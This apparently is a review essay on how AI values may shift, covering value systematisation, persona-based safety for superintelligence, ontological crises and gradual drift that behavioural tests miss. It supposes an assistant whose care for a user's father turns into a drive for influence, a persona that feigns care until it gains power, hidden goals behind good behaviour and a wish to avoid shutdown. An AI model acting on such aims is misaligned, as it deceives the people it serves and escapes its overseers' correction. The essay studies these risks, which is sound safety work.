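Suppose an assistant has learned to phone Ana's father, remember what he says and make him glad to hear from it. These habits could become parts of a concern for his welfare or of a drive to gain influence over him. Both are simple summaries of the habits, and both fit everything the assistant has done so far. Ngo gives similar examples. A mixture of obedience and human morality might turn into doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions, and a wish to seem trustworthy might turn into a wish for influence.

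This is not an ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense, because no input has become undefined. Changes in the world model still matter, because they affect which values are simple. A value is easy to represent if the agent already uses the relevant concept to predict the world. Ngo says it would be odd to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods. Conversely, an assistant that learned a good general concept of influence would have a new, compact way to summarise its old habits.

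One critic asked why an agent should do this. In the critic's example, an agent that knows everything about the world and loves two people, Alice and Bob, might work to improve the whole economy for their sake, but it would have no reason to start loving the economy. The critic thought that people who come to value the broader thing for itself have lost track of why they wanted it. Ngo agreed about the ideal agent but answered that real agents have poor models, and that their old values are often too vague to settle a conflict that a broader value can settle. Another commenter pointed out that experts often move from the general to the specific, as when strong chess players replace simple rules about the value of each piece with many exceptions.

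Ngo also allows for values to move in that direction, which he calls value concretisation. An AI that wants resources may end up wanting money if it is then trained only in settings where money is the sole resource. This could benefit people. If a system behaves well only as a means to some hidden goal, and that goal rarely affects what it does, further training might remove the goal and leave the good behaviour.

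### Concepts that no human has had

The argument about personas assumed that the network had read about characters in situations like the ones it will face. In *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, Bostock (2026) accepts that the persona selection model is roughly right but argues that relying on it will still fail for an artificial superintelligence (ASI).

Bostock argues that a persona can affect both which plans a model considers and which one it chooses. Suppose a robot with a friendly persona is trying to make coffee and a baby is in the way. It won't think of kicking the baby aside, or if it does, it will see that the plan ends with a kicked baby and choose another. This works because the persona has views about babies. A superintelligence would also have concepts that no author has had. Bostock invents words for them and asks what a virtuous character would think about "plorking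 humanity's greenge". The network would have to extrapolate without any example of a kind superintelligence. Bostock points out that natural latents offer no guarantee here, because a superintelligence would predict the world better than people do.

People would also have to extrapolate if they became much more intelligent, but Bostock thinks they would do it differently. In Bostock's account, a person has a model of how the world is and a related model of how they would like it to be, and keeps adjusting both in response to new experience and feedback. A language model would become superintelligent largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics. Bostock is unsure how human values form and relies only on the two processes being clearly different. Even if a person and a language model started with similar values, there is no reason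 to expect them to end up with the same ones.

Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that people who enhanced their own brains would also have no kind superintelligence to imitate, so the argument may count against every route to greater intelligence. Another thought human enhancement would at least be slower, which would leave more time to make decent choices.

Another critic doubted that there would be any leap, because a model in training never has to guess what a superintelligence would do. The critic expected the motives that earlier training strengthened to mostly persist, so the real danger would be a persona that had only pretended to care and would stop pretending once it had power. Bostock replied that the parts of a network that predict human writing would contribute least to its cleverest reasoning, so training would favour newer parts. The critic answered that those newer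 parts would mostly be problem-solving skills, which can serve any goal, and that developers could keep alternating this training with character training.

One commenter suggested studying the training methods of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. DeepSeek found that training on reasoning problems damaged a model's ordinary writing, so it alternated this with language training to repair the damage. Comparing a model's values before and after this kind of training would show how much they shift, at least below superintelligence. Another commenter would avoid the leap to superintelligence by building AIs of roughly human ability, whose personas can come from existing text, to do safety research and work on the harder problem.

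Bostock is right that good behaviour with familiar concepts is weak evidence of good behaviour with unfamiliar ones. But the persona might still choose well, because it could judge an unfamiliar act partly by its familiar effects, such as whether people would die or be deceived. It couldn't do this for effects that can't be described in human terms, though people who learned about those effects would have no settled view of them either. The persona's choice about them might therefore differ from the one people would eventually endorse and still not contradict anything they value now.

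### How people cope

Wei Dai's 2012 discussion of ontological crises in humans begins with a household robot that collects spare change and models the world as everyday objects. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function requires a list of objects with shapes and colours as input.

People learn physics without their values breaking down, although it is doubtful that they have utility functions. Dai suggests that this is because they never replace their everyday concepts with those of physics. They still divide the world into themselves, other people and inert matter, and their values still apply to those things. They just add some rules for when to consult physics. For example, an engineer can calculate the load on a bridge without deciding which movements of particles count as pain.

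Language models probably resemble people in this respect. A model learns about quarks and grandfathers from the same text, and learning more about quarks needn't change what it has learned about grandfathers. The standard example of an ontological crisis, a switch from classical to quantum physics, therefore seems unlikely to disrupt a language model's values.

*Ontological Crisis*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum, gives the loss of religious faith as a clear human example. Dai disagrees, arguing that someone who stops believing in God still sees much the same world of people and matter. Some commenters thought this underrated the damage, because a person whose duties all come from what God wants would be left with none. Another commenter described about two weeks of depression after concluding that the universe had no meaning. It ended when they realised that they still cared about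 things and didn't need the universe to supply a reason.

That recovery suggests an advantage of having many separate values. A person whose values do not all depend on one belief can lose that belief and still have other values to guide their decisions. An agent with a single utility function lacks this protection, and so does an agent that has systematised all its values into one.

Dai doubts that the human method will always work, because it gives no guidance for a future in which minds have vast numbers of copies or merge into groups with no clear boundaries. AI systems are already in a similar position, since many copies of one assistant run at once. A persona learned from human writing has a concept of "me" based on having one body and one life. For an assistant, "me" could refer to the weights, the character or a single conversation, and a wish to keep a promise or avoid being shut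 down would mean something different in each case. Turner's question about a robot that discovers it is a program on many servers raises the same difficulty. Dai also thinks there may be no principled translation, because evolution produced human concepts without any plan for revising them.

### Sudden failure and gradual drift

The spare-change robot fails suddenly and visibly. Levy's robots also failed visibly when the encoder changed, because a robot that loses its values in this way can no longer insert a peg. A change that leaves the agent competent is harder to notice, and may go unnoticed if it happens slowly.

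The two-number encoder can show why. Suppose that instead of swapping its numbers at once, it turns its code by one degree at each update. After a total turn of θ degrees, the frozen weights give the wanted state a score of cos θ and the unwanted state a score of sin θ:

| Updates | Score of the wanted state | Score of the unwanted state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
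| 44 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 46 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

An agent that picks the option with the higher score chooses correctly for 44 updates and wrongly from the 46th. The gap between the scores shrinks gradually from the start. Someone who tracked the gap would see this, but someone who tested only the agent's choices would get no warning.

In Armstrong's example of a sorting machine, a series of sound steps hides an ambiguity. The machine at first detects only colour and works in a factory where every red object is a cube. When it leaves the factory, the natural way to extend its reward is to keep counting red objects. When it later learns to see shapes, counting red objects is still the natural choice. Neither step offers a real alternative, but comparing the final model directly with the original factory shows that the reward could have been for cubes all along. Armstrong therefore recommends checking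 for splintering relative to the training situation itself rather than the most recent version.

But old test cases won't reveal every change. If an assistant's concern for Ana's father has turned into a wish for influence over him, it can still phone him on the same days and speak to him just as kindly. Ngo suggests that the internal representation of good behaviour might barely change in such a case. The behaviour would have become a means of gaining influence, and the difference might appear only when the assistant could gain more of it by neglecting him.
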